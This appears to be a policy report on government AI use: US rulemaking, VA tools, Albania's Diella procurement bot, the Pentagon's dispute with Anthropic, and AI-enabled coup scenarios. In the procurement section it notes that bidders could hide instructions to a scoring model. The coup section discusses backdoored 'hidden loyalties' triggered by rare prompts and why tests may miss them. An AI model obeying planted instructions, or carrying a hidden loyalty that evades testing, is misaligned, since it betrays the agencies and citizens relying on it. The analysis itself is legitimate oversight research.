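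The explanation for a rule appears mainly in its preamble, which the presenter dismissed as mostly "word salad". Suppose Gemini drafts a rule on truck brakes and justifies a stopping distance of 80 metres by citing a study that does not support it. A manufacturer who sues can find the error just by reading the study. Even if 80 metres is a sensible figure, the department may lose, because courts generally judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when making it. The department would then have to start again, and using the 20-minute draft would have delayed the rule by years.

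Critics disagree about how much AI to allow. Skerry (2026), writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, argues that the federal government should not use AI in rulemaking at all. Ascher thinks it can help review research, set out opposing views and find weaknesses in a draft, as long as responsible officials can check the result. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thinks it makes sense to try the tools, but with a lot of scepticism. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

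Ascher's condition is the most useful test because it separates tasks by how easy they are to check. An official who knows the law on brakes can see at once which of an AI's objections to her draft have merit, but to verify a finished AI preamble on a subject she does not know, she has to redo most of the research. The second situation becomes more common as experienced rule writers leave.

### Reading the public's comments

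AI is already more common at a later stage of rulemaking, when agencies review public comments. Deputy Transportation Secretary Steven Bradbury says in *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026) that AI helps his department digest the tens of thousands of comments that a complex rule can attract. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also uses generative AI to analyse comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

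Using AI to summarize public comments could save a lot of time. At three minutes each, 30,000 comments take 1,500 hours to read, and chatbots make it easier for the public to send more. But the British tool Consult could overlook a rare reply and still score well, and a court may strike down an American agency's rule if the agency overlooks one. An agency can answer 20,000 copies of a campaign letter once, but it also needs to answer one engineer's evidence that a proposed valve fails in cold weather, which it cannot do if the summary omits that evidence.

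Suppliers can make this problem harder to detect. The housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau use a tool called SweetREX in regulatory work. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, points out that rulemaking law emphasises openness, while procurement law favours quick commercial deals that often include no thorough audit. If someone challenges a rule, the agency may have to explain a system it has no contractual right to examine.

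Little of the promised acceleration in federal rulemaking had appeared by early 2026. A leaked DOGE presentation from 2025 called for eliminating half of all federal regulations, with AI drafting the documents. A later post on Notice & Comment found that the expected surge of proposals had not reached the White House office that reviews them. The Transportation Department had used AI to draft at least one aviation rule, which was still unpublished. Two administration technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a federal effort, and one called the claim "very much a marketing thing".

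### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

Clinical staff at Veterans Affairs can also use two AI chat tools, VA GPT and Copilot Chat, and the department is testing another system that drafts appointment notes. The VA's inspector general studied the tools from October 2025 to February 2026. According to FedScoop, the inspector general found that the department had provided the chat tools without proper oversight while following the administration's push to reduce oversight.

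The VA watchdog's preliminary report warned of a "potential patient safety risk". FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use* quotes its finding that the health service had no formal mechanism to "identify, track, or resolve" the risks of generative AI. For example, a doctor might ask a chat tool to summarise a patient's history and get a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy. If she notices, she will correct it, but without a place to report the error, nobody will learn whether the same thing is happening in other hospitals.

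The inspector general did not report that the tools had injured anyone, but the VA could not show that they were safe because it did not track errors. The system for drafting notes appeared to have more oversight, which suggests that the VA could supervise such tools when it chose to.

### Tools or procedures?

The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argues that better tools will achieve little while government procedures stay the same. The main example in *AI in government* (Lewis, 2026) is the federal government's retirement files, many of them on paper in an underground store at Boyers, Pennsylvania. AI could extract the data from a scanned file in seconds, but someone would still have to find the paper and carry it out. Lewis calls this "faster inefficiency" because the retired employee would wait almost as long as before.

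The limit is easy to calculate. If AI makes one stage of a process s times faster, and that stage used to take a fraction d of the total time, then:

new time / old time = (1 − d) + d/s

Suppose drafting takes a quarter of the time needed to make a regulation. A tool that drafts ten times faster would reduce the total time to 77.5% of what it was (0.75 + 0.025). Even instant drafting could not reduce it below 75%, because research, White House review and public comment would take as long as before.

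Lewis therefore wants agencies to define the problem first, change the process around it, and start with small pilots in areas such as search, data cleaning and customer service. She also warns against letting suppliers define the problem. Budget rules often stop agencies from keeping what they save, and past savings from cloud computing rarely reached the taxpayer.

Her argument explains Transportation's position well but fits the humanities grants less well. The problem there was that officials had removed nearly every obstacle between ChatGPT's answer and the cancellation. The trip to Boyers protects nobody, but giving grant holders a chance to object might have spared the endowment a lawsuit. The federal government has often kept the slow procedures and neglected the protective ones. Approving a survey can take nine months, while most high-impact AI systems operate without complete safety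 information.

### Did AI replace the people who left?

The Transportation Department lost 4,000 of its 57,000 people, so each remaining employee would have to do about 7.5% more (57,000/53,000) to maintain its output. That is equivalent to three extra hours of work in a 40-hour week. The best British estimate of the time Copilot saves, from the randomised trial at HMRC, was about one hour a week. American officials may gain more from other tools, but they would need about three times that saving to make up for the department's cuts, which were far smaller than the 16% planned at the VA. This calculation also treats staff as interchangeable, but time saved on emails does not replace a lawyer's knowledge of 20 years of pipeline cases.

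Bradbury's strongest evidence that AI has added capacity is his claim that his department now develops software in about 18 weeks instead of 18 months. If this is right, the gain is far larger than any in the British trials. But the figure comes from the department itself, and the comparison is only useful if the new projects are as large and reliable as the old ones. He also said that 80% of staff were exploring uses of AI, but that doesn't show how much work they finish.

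DOGE claimed on its website to have saved $110 billion by ending contracts, grants and leases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) that some of the estimates were wrong or lacked evidence. One entry listed $1.7 billion in savings from a military health contract that nobody had ended or reduced. DOGE did not respond to GAO's questions.

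The Department of Homeland Security claimed that its contract terminations could avoid up to $10.5 billion in costs. GAO's *DHS Contracts* (2026) concluded that these savings would not fully materialise, partly because the department had counted the most it could ever have spent. By March 2026, it had released $249 million in committed funds and committed another $157 million to settlements and remaining work, according to ExecutiveGov, for a net saving of $92 million. Later savings may add to this, but they are unlikely to bring the total close to the original figure. Neither audit measured the effect of AI, but both show that an agency's own announcement is poor evidence of what a rapid programme has achieved.

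Disability claims at the VA would make a better test, because the department counts them. It receives more than two million a year and took 130 days on average to decide one, according to an official's email from March 2025. A small pilot using AI and other automation had processed 3% of recent claims in under 30 days, and the official hoped to raise this to 30% and beyond. If those claims would otherwise have taken the average time, the pilot shortened the overall average by about three days, and reaching 30% would shorten it by about 30. But the claims in the pilot may have been simple ones that staff would have decided quickly anyway.

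The VA could settle this with a randomised trial comparing the new process with the old one on days taken, hours of staff time and the proportion of decisions overturned on appeal. The appeal figure matters because a wrong refusal closes a claim as quickly as a correct one. The VA would have to run the trial while it still has the staff who handle the old process. In the same month as the email, DOGE officials proposed consolidating the claims department by relying more on AI.

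## Albania's AI minister for public procurement

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a chatbot on the state's website, as a minister who would make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100 per cent free of corruption", Brussels Signal (2025) reports. A tender is the procedure in which a public body invites companies to compete for a contract. Rama promised to take decisions on tenders away from officials altogether, whereas the American agencies used AI to help officials decide. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that the European Commission regularly criticises corruption in public tenders in its annual reports on Albania, a candidate for EU membership.

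### From chatbot to minister

Diella, whose name means "sun", started work on 19 January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the portal that offers about 95% of the state's services for citizens. By September 2025, it had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital stamp, according to a government description in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. These figures show that people used the chatbot to obtain documents, but they don't cover tenders.

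The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. El País does not name a specific model. Diella has no staff, building or budget of its own.

Rama described Diella's role in incompatible ways. He said that ministries would gradually lose the power to choose winning bids, but MercoPress (2025) also quotes him as saying that bids had been "definitively removed from the hands of ministers". On 18 September he used his speaking time in parliament to show a recorded video of Diella as a woman in traditional dress. Fortune (2025) reports that the script described Diella as "not here to replace people, but to help them".

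### Who answers for it

Diella has no legal power. DW reports that the president's list of the 16-member cabinet did not include it. Two presidential decrees instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of a virtual minister.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down those passages, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure without a constitutional basis. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”*, it held that the passages addressed only the prime minister, so they were not general rules it could review in the abstract. It also held that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers, because they had not shown an infringement of their own powers.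 The court therefore did not decide whether a government may present a program as a minister.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought that the court should have decided the question and that a minister must be a human who bears political and legal responsibility. A third judge agreed with the result but warned that the majority's broader reasoning could make later cases harder to bring, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin*.

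The government won, but the court's reasoning leaves little of what was originally promised for Diella. The court described Diella as a data-processing tool without legal personality, and said that technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Officials who use AI need a clear legal basis and human oversight, and must be able to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated its data. The official legally empowered to make a decision remains responsible for it.

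This rule prevents a ministry from blaming the chatbot, but it can put responsibility on someone who could not have prevented the error. If a fault at AKSHI distorts a score, the official who signs the award must answer for it, even if she cannot inspect the system.

### What Diella has done in tenders

By late 2026 Diella had apparently not carried out any step of a real tender. In September, Reida Kashta, head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that staff had only just finished writing its technical specifications, according to El País.

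On 17 November Rama said Albania was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. In the speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he described Diella as "being prepared" to help with specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids. The agency's introduction to the speech states that people will still make the decisions. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for particular steps, and said anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand. In an undated statement in the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the target was to bring AI into procurement in the autumn of the following year.

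The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a plan in which Diella drafts terms of reference, proposes eligibility criteria and price limits, and checks bidders' documents. A human expert reviews each recommendation before it becomes official, and the system keeps an audit trail. This role is much closer to an assistant's than to that of a minister who awards contracts.

### Where a tender can go wrong

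Suppose a ministry wants to buy 1,000 laptops and an official wants a particular company to win. The official could, for example, specify a maximum weight that only one manufacturer's laptop meets. Software could compare the requirement with the products on sale and warn that only one qualifies. But it could not determine whether staff who travel need such a light laptop, or whether the ministry needs new laptops at all. It could also propose a price limit based on past contracts, but if corrupt officials had inflated those prices, the limit would be too high.

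Next come the criteria, which determine who may bid and how the ministry compares the offers. A rule that bidders must have a turnover of €50 million can exclude every small competitor. Software could count how many registered companies would qualify before the ministry publishes the rule. The weights are harder to police because many different choices are defensible. In this example, the price score is the lowest price divided by the firm's own price, times 100:

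| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €1.0 million | €1.2 million |
| Price score | 100 | 83.3 |
| Quality score | 70 | 85 |
| Total if price counts for 70% | 91.0 | 83.8 |
| Total if price counts for 40% | 82.0 | 84.3 |

Firm B wins whenever price counts for less than about 47% of the score. An official who expects these bids can therefore choose the winner by setting the weight, even if the system then scores the bids without bias.

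Software can help most with scoring bids. It can apply the same formula to every bid, check tax certificates against public registers, and flag bids that share so much text that the firms may have written them together. It can also stop a committee from rejecting an unwanted bidder over a missing document. Quality is harder to score because a language model may reward a well-written proposal from a company that cannot deliver. Bidders could also hide instructions to the model in their documents, or test many versions of a proposal on a similar model before submitting one.

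At the award stage, the system can publish the scores and the reasons immediately, so anyone can see when an official departs from the ranking. But the official could still avoid the system by negotiating directly with one supplier, or let the winner bid low and raise the price later through amendments. Poor work also appears only after the award, so analyzing the bids would not reveal it. The Open Contracting Partnership (2021), which campaigns for open procurement data, describes a school in Ferizaj, Kosovo, that cost almost €2 million. A year after it was built, staff had to screw the window frames to keep the windows from falling on students.

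A losing bidder can appeal, and AI could make appeals cheaper by helping a small firm find the error in a 500-page file. Software could also flag a company whose rivals keep withdrawing their appeals, but it could not show whether they withdrew because their cases were weak or because someone had threatened them.

### The investigation into AKSHI

Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) are investigating leaders of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. They allege that AKSHI officials took bribes to manipulate tenders for a criminal group, which obtained contracts worth tens of millions of euros. Albeu's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj, paraqitet në SPAK për dosjen e tenderave* reports that the prosecutors suspect the former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy of using unlawful criteria to favour certain companies. The prosecutors accuse two other men of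 intimidating competitors into dropping their appeals, and a former deputy police chief of Tirana of belonging to the criminal group. The authorities have seized assets worth more than €40 million.

These are allegations, and Karçanaj was still under investigation in November 2026. By then, the High Court had replaced her house arrest with a travel ban and a requirement to report to the police twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. El País reports no sign that anyone had used Diella's own platform for wrongdoing.

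The case is relevant to Diella, although the chatbot had no part in it. Prosecutors allege abuse in the criteria and the appeals, where an automated scorer would help least. If they are right, software that scored every bid accurately under the same criteria could have chosen the same winners.

### How the opportunity for capture moves

Automating a decision takes discretion from the people who used to make it, but someone still has to write the rules, hold the data and maintain the system. Anyone who does one of these jobs has a way to control the outcome. Rama plans to give every business a virtual file that draws on more than 40 public registers. This would save honest companies a lot of paperwork, but an insider could disqualify a bidder by delaying the update of one tax record. Someone with access to the bids before the deadline could tell a favoured firm what price to beat.

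Maintenance may be the hardest to monitor. In the laptop example with price weighted at 40%, raising Firm A's quality score from 70 to 74 would make it the winner. Whoever controls the model's instructions could raise the score that much by changing a sentence about what counts as good service, and the written assessment would still look reasonable. An update by the model's supplier could have a similar effect without corrupt intent.

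Centralisation can also reduce average corruption while making the worst case more severe. Suppose 50 purchasing offices each independently have a 10% chance of being corrupt. On average, 10% of tenders are rigged, and most offices are very unlikely to be corrupt at once. If one central system with a 5% chance of capture replaces them, the expected share of rigged tenders falls to 5%, but if the system is captured, a single group controls every tender. A country might reasonably accept that greater risk if outsiders could detect capture quickly, and one system is easier to inspect than 50 offices.

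If officials can freely overrule Diella, a corrupt official keeps the power that Rama promised to take away, but if they cannot overrule it at all, whoever controls the system decides. It would be better than either to let officials overrule it only with a published reason, provided that AKSHI cannot edit the record. Auditors from outside the agency should also be able to rerun old tenders after every update and compare the results. Albania had not disclosed enough for this kind of scrutiny when Georg Neumann of the Open Contracting Partnership complained of "very little transparency around what exactly the AI is presenting", as quoted by DESIblitz.

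### Why the idea still has a case

Albania has made some progress without an AI minister. Rama said in his November speech that contracts negotiated without competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the year before the speech. He also said only 23% of Albanian contracts in 2025 had a single bidder, compared with 32.3% in the EU. In Serbia the share was 50.75% of procedures in 2024, although the country has most modern procurement tools on paper, according to CEVES.

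Rama chose these figures to defend his reforms. They count procedures rather than money, so a few large negotiated contracts could matter more than hundreds of small competitive ones. Rigging is also possible when the share of single bids is low. If a firm wins because its rivals were afraid to appeal, the tender is still recorded as having several bidders. CEP's *Lex Specialis as Modus Operandi* (2025) finds that Albania's procurement law largely matches EU law, though only partially for concessions and public-private partnerships, and notes serious concerns about procurement in practice.

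Better evidence comes from India and Indonesia, where regions adopted electronic procurement at different times. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers, Olken and Pande, 2016) found no evidence that electronic procurement lowered prices. But road quality improved in India, delays shrank in Indonesia, and the winning companies more often came from outside the region. This suggests that electronic procurement helped capable firms that local officials might otherwise have kept out.

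The strongest argument for Diella builds on this result. A company from another city could find a tender, understand the rules and submit a bid without knowing anyone in the ministry, and the software could check thousands of contracts for patterns that no auditor has time to look for. But the Indian and Indonesian systems mainly put documents and bids online and left the decisions to people. Their results support opening tenders to more bidders and observers, which Albania could do without using a language model to score anything.

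### The Emirati plans

The United Arab Emirates has announced a broader programme. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to use AI to draft laws, track their effects through data from courts and public services, and suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The emirate of Abu Dhabi separately plans to spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to make its government "AI-native" by 2027.

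The 70% is a forecast, and the 13 billion dirhams measure spending, not improvements in services. A faster first draft helps only if the whole process gets shorter and the finished laws do not need more corrections, which is also true of the regulations that American officials want to draft with Gemini. The government could test this by publishing how long each law took from proposal to enactment and any later amendments that fixed drafting errors.

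Capture would be harder to expose in the United Arab Emirates than in Albania, where opposition politicians could at least challenge the prime minister's project in court and prosecutors could investigate the agency behind it. The Emirates' Federal National Council can debate federal bills and propose changes but cannot block them, and the rulers appoint half of its members. Few people outside the government would have both access to the system's instructions and the power to object to them.

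## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the checks on government use of AI

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model, Claude, for two purposes, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. Unlike the Albanian case, where the danger was that insiders would gain control of the government's AI, this dispute involved a supplier trying to limit what the government could do with AI. The lawsuits that followed revealed an unusual amount of detail about who can restrain a government that uses AI.

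### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

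In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so he objected even to uses that might be legal. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

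On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they treat Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

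Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

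### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
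| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Lin also found that the government should have heard Anthropic before acting. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes her view that the risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding. She accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier.

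In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, viewed the case as a contract dispute. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his reasoning that the Pentagon had hired Anthropic and tried to expand the relationship even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic rejected the "all lawful uses" clause. Katsas also held that a supplier "manipulates" a product by training it to refuse tasks. He wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

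Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, she argued that because "manipulate" appears alongside sabotage and malicious functions in the statute, it should mean something similarly deceptive. Otherwise, the government could exclude any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes.

The two courts can both be right about the statutes, because the wording differs, but they disagree about the motive. Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the refusal, rather than years of advocacy, led the Pentagon to drop Claude. It explains less well why Hegseth then forbade contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which was also at issue in the California case. Government lawyers did not defend a ban that broad. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*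 reports that the Justice Department told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon.

The Pentagon also narrowed its technical case. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped the claim about deployed models, and the D.C. Circuit relied on Anthropic's control over training and future updates. That control poses a real risk, but the same risk applies to every company that trains a model.

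On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

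For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from other agencies. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. The California court record mentions only the two exclusions that Anthropic refused to give up.

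### Who should decide which uses are acceptable

The government holds that elected leaders, bound by law, should decide how the military fights. Voters can remove a president but have no say over the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a supplier creates uncertainty during operations if it reserves control over lawful uses. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could phone them for an exception to a restriction. An officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to return a call. And if a weapons system combined models from three suppliers, the military could use it only in ways that all three allowed.

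The supplier holds that nobody should have to sell a product for a use they consider dangerous or wrong. The developer may also know better than the customer where a model fails. "Lawful" is a less definite limit than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers are the first to decide what the law permits, often in secret. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for four years even though government lawyers had warned before it began that its method might be illegal.

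The two principles are compatible as long as the government can buy elsewhere and the supplier can refuse to sell. They conflict when the government compels or punishes the supplier, or when it depends so heavily on one supplier that a refusal leaves it without a tool it needs.

Neither side's preferred clause is much of a check on its own. A clause allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the government to judge its own conduct. Anthropic's exclusions existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. If an agency had used Claude to search the phone records of millions of Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out only if an insider had told the company or the press.

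### What it costs to switch models

By early 2026 the Pentagon had begun to depend on Claude. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used prompts and workflows built with Claude's coding tool. A source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven to remove Claude (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*).

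Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Military Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching large datasets with Excel. Others delayed the switch because they expected the dispute to end. After the blacklisting, the military kept using Claude during the conflict with Iran.

The move went faster than Saunders had feared. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline expired at the start of September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the department was close to finishing the move on its classified systems. A month later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.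 Sankar has a commercial interest in saying so, and nobody has published a comparison of the old and new systems' performance. If he is right, the switch took about seven months.

Replacing a model takes more work when more tasks rely on it, because a prompt that works well with one model may fail with another. If an agency has 60 AI workflows and a team needs two weeks to rebuild and test each, one team would need 120 weeks. Five teams could finish in 24 weeks, just within a 180-day deadline. An agency can save much of this time by keeping a second approved model and a set of past cases with known correct answers, so that it can test a replacement immediately. But it has to pay for both before it needs them, when they look wasteful.

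The effect of losing access depends on where the model runs. A copy on the military's own systems keeps working even if its supplier objects, though the supplier won't replace it and it will fall behind newer models. A service that an agency reaches over the internet can become unavailable within hours. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its platform for federal agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. Three days later, the health department was asking its staff to find out what depended on Claude. The government cut off its own access in these cases, but a supplier's bankruptcy, a court order or a cyberattack could end access with even less notice.

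Being able to switch AI suppliers easily protects a government from them, but it also makes a supplier's refusal less effective. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If four of five suppliers refuse a use and the fifth accepts it, the government can still go ahead.

### Officials and soldiers who refuse

People inside government have often been a stronger check on it than its suppliers. An official who receives an illegal order can refuse it, carry it out slowly, report it or resign. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, several military commanders refused orders. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

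Numbers make this check stronger. If an order needs the cooperation of n people, and each would independently refuse with probability r, then:

chance that at least one refuses = 1 − (1 − r)^n

If only one person in 100 would refuse an order, and carrying it out takes 300 people, there is a 95% chance that at least one will refuse. If AI does most of the work and only three people are needed, the chance falls to 3%.

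The formula overstates the protection because people do not decide independently. Many follow their colleagues, and a commander can replace a single soldier who refuses. Robodebt went ahead even though it needed the cooperation of far more than 300 officials, several of whom knew about the legal warnings. Refusal seems to work better against an obviously illegal order carried out in public, such as sending troops to a parliament, than against a doubtful scheme that reaches officials as routine paperwork.

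Officials can also stall lawful policies they dislike, which frustrates the voters who chose those policies. Replacing some of these officials with AI may therefore make a government more democratic in ordinary times but more dangerous in a crisis. Preserving the refusal of illegal orders matters more than preserving every kind of delay.

### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain how losing this check could end in a seizure of power. Their argument has four main steps:

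1. To take or keep power illegally, a leader has always needed many people, such as soldiers, police and officials. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails.
2. AI systems could eventually do much of this work, including planning, hacking, surveillance and controlling weapons.
3. A small group could gain control of that labour in three ways. Leaders could openly deploy systems that obey them personally rather than the law. Somebody could train a hidden loyalty into systems that others then deploy. Or the group could have sole access to systems far more capable than anyone else's.
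4. The group could then turn the armed forces' AI against the state, build up a force of its own or, if it already governs, dismantle the remaining checks one at a time.

The second step is a forecast, because in 2026 the US military uses AI to analyse intelligence, plan operations and help choose targets, but people still carry out most of the physical work. Davidson and colleagues reply that a coup does not need a fully automated army, since small forces have succeeded when other units did not intervene. This is a fair reply, but it means human soldiers would still decide the outcome by choosing whether to intervene.

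Hidden loyalties may be the least certain of the three routes. Saboteurs would have to get one past the tests that the military runs on every model, although those tests find only what the testers think to try. If a model betrays its users only in response to a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of finding it. But the saboteurs would also struggle to test the model, because they cannot rehearse the betrayal under realistic conditions without risking discovery, and later training may weaken the loyalty without their noticing.

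Sole access to new AI models matters only if it gives a large lead. Forethought reports that a recent executive order gives parts of the US government privileged access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, as METR's measurements suggested, a 30-day lead would let the government's AI complete tasks about 19% longer, which would hardly decide a coup. A secret government project that stayed a year ahead would be three doublings ahead, so its AI could complete tasks eight times as long.

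AI systems that openly obey whoever is in charge are the most plausible route to a coup, because they require neither sabotage nor a technical lead. A government only has to buy them and then stop employing the people who might have objected. Technical work to make AI do what its user wants would not help, and could make things worse if the user is planning the coup.

Abuse of power short of a coup is more likely. A leader could use cheap AI surveillance to find something to prosecute in the life of every political opponent. In the past this would have taken thousands of investigators, some of whom might have revealed it.

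### Rules and records for government AI

AI companies and legislatures can learn little about how governments use AI, according to Forethought, the research organisation that published the argument about coups. Government contracts often forbid the companies to keep any data about how officials use a model. The military version of Claude, for example, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. Legislatures have the authority to ask, but the most dangerous uses are usually secret, and few lawmakers have staff who could assess them.

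It therefore calls on Congress to put limits into law. Only an internal Pentagon directive now governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time. No specific rules govern the military's use of general-purpose AI. The annual defence and intelligence bills are a good opportunity, because Congress has to pass them. They could cap the amount of autonomous force that one person may command, require several people to authorise its use, or require weapons to be inoperable in certain places.

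The equipment could enforce some of these limits, and Congress and the courts could deal with violations. Such limits also leave less room for legal dispute. It is easier to agree on whether one officer controls more than 50 armed drones than on whether a programme counts as "mass surveillance", which lawyers could argue about for years.

The main objection to legal limits is that they would slow the military down while its rivals automate freely. Forethought accepts that this is a real drawback, since protecting democracy is of little use if the country loses to a foreign power, and it prefers safeguards that sacrifice little capability. The rules would have to distinguish between deploying armed drones in an American city, where requiring a second signature would do almost no harm, and intercepting a missile, where waiting for one could get people killed.

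Forethought also proposes that agencies keep comprehensive logs of their AI use as federal records. Software would flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee, whistleblowers could take classified matters to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office would get more capacity to audit secret programmes. AI could make this kind of oversight easier, as ChatGPT's stored answers did in the lawsuit over the humanities grants.

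A log preserves evidence of a legally doubtful order until a court or committee can decide, though it does not stop the order. The executive would hold the records of its own misconduct, however, and could classify them or switch off the logging. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring agencies to send a copy to another branch of government immediately, so that a gap in the record would alert that branch to a possible problem. The copies would also tempt foreign spies, which is a reason to log the most powerful uses of AI first rather than every email an official drafts.

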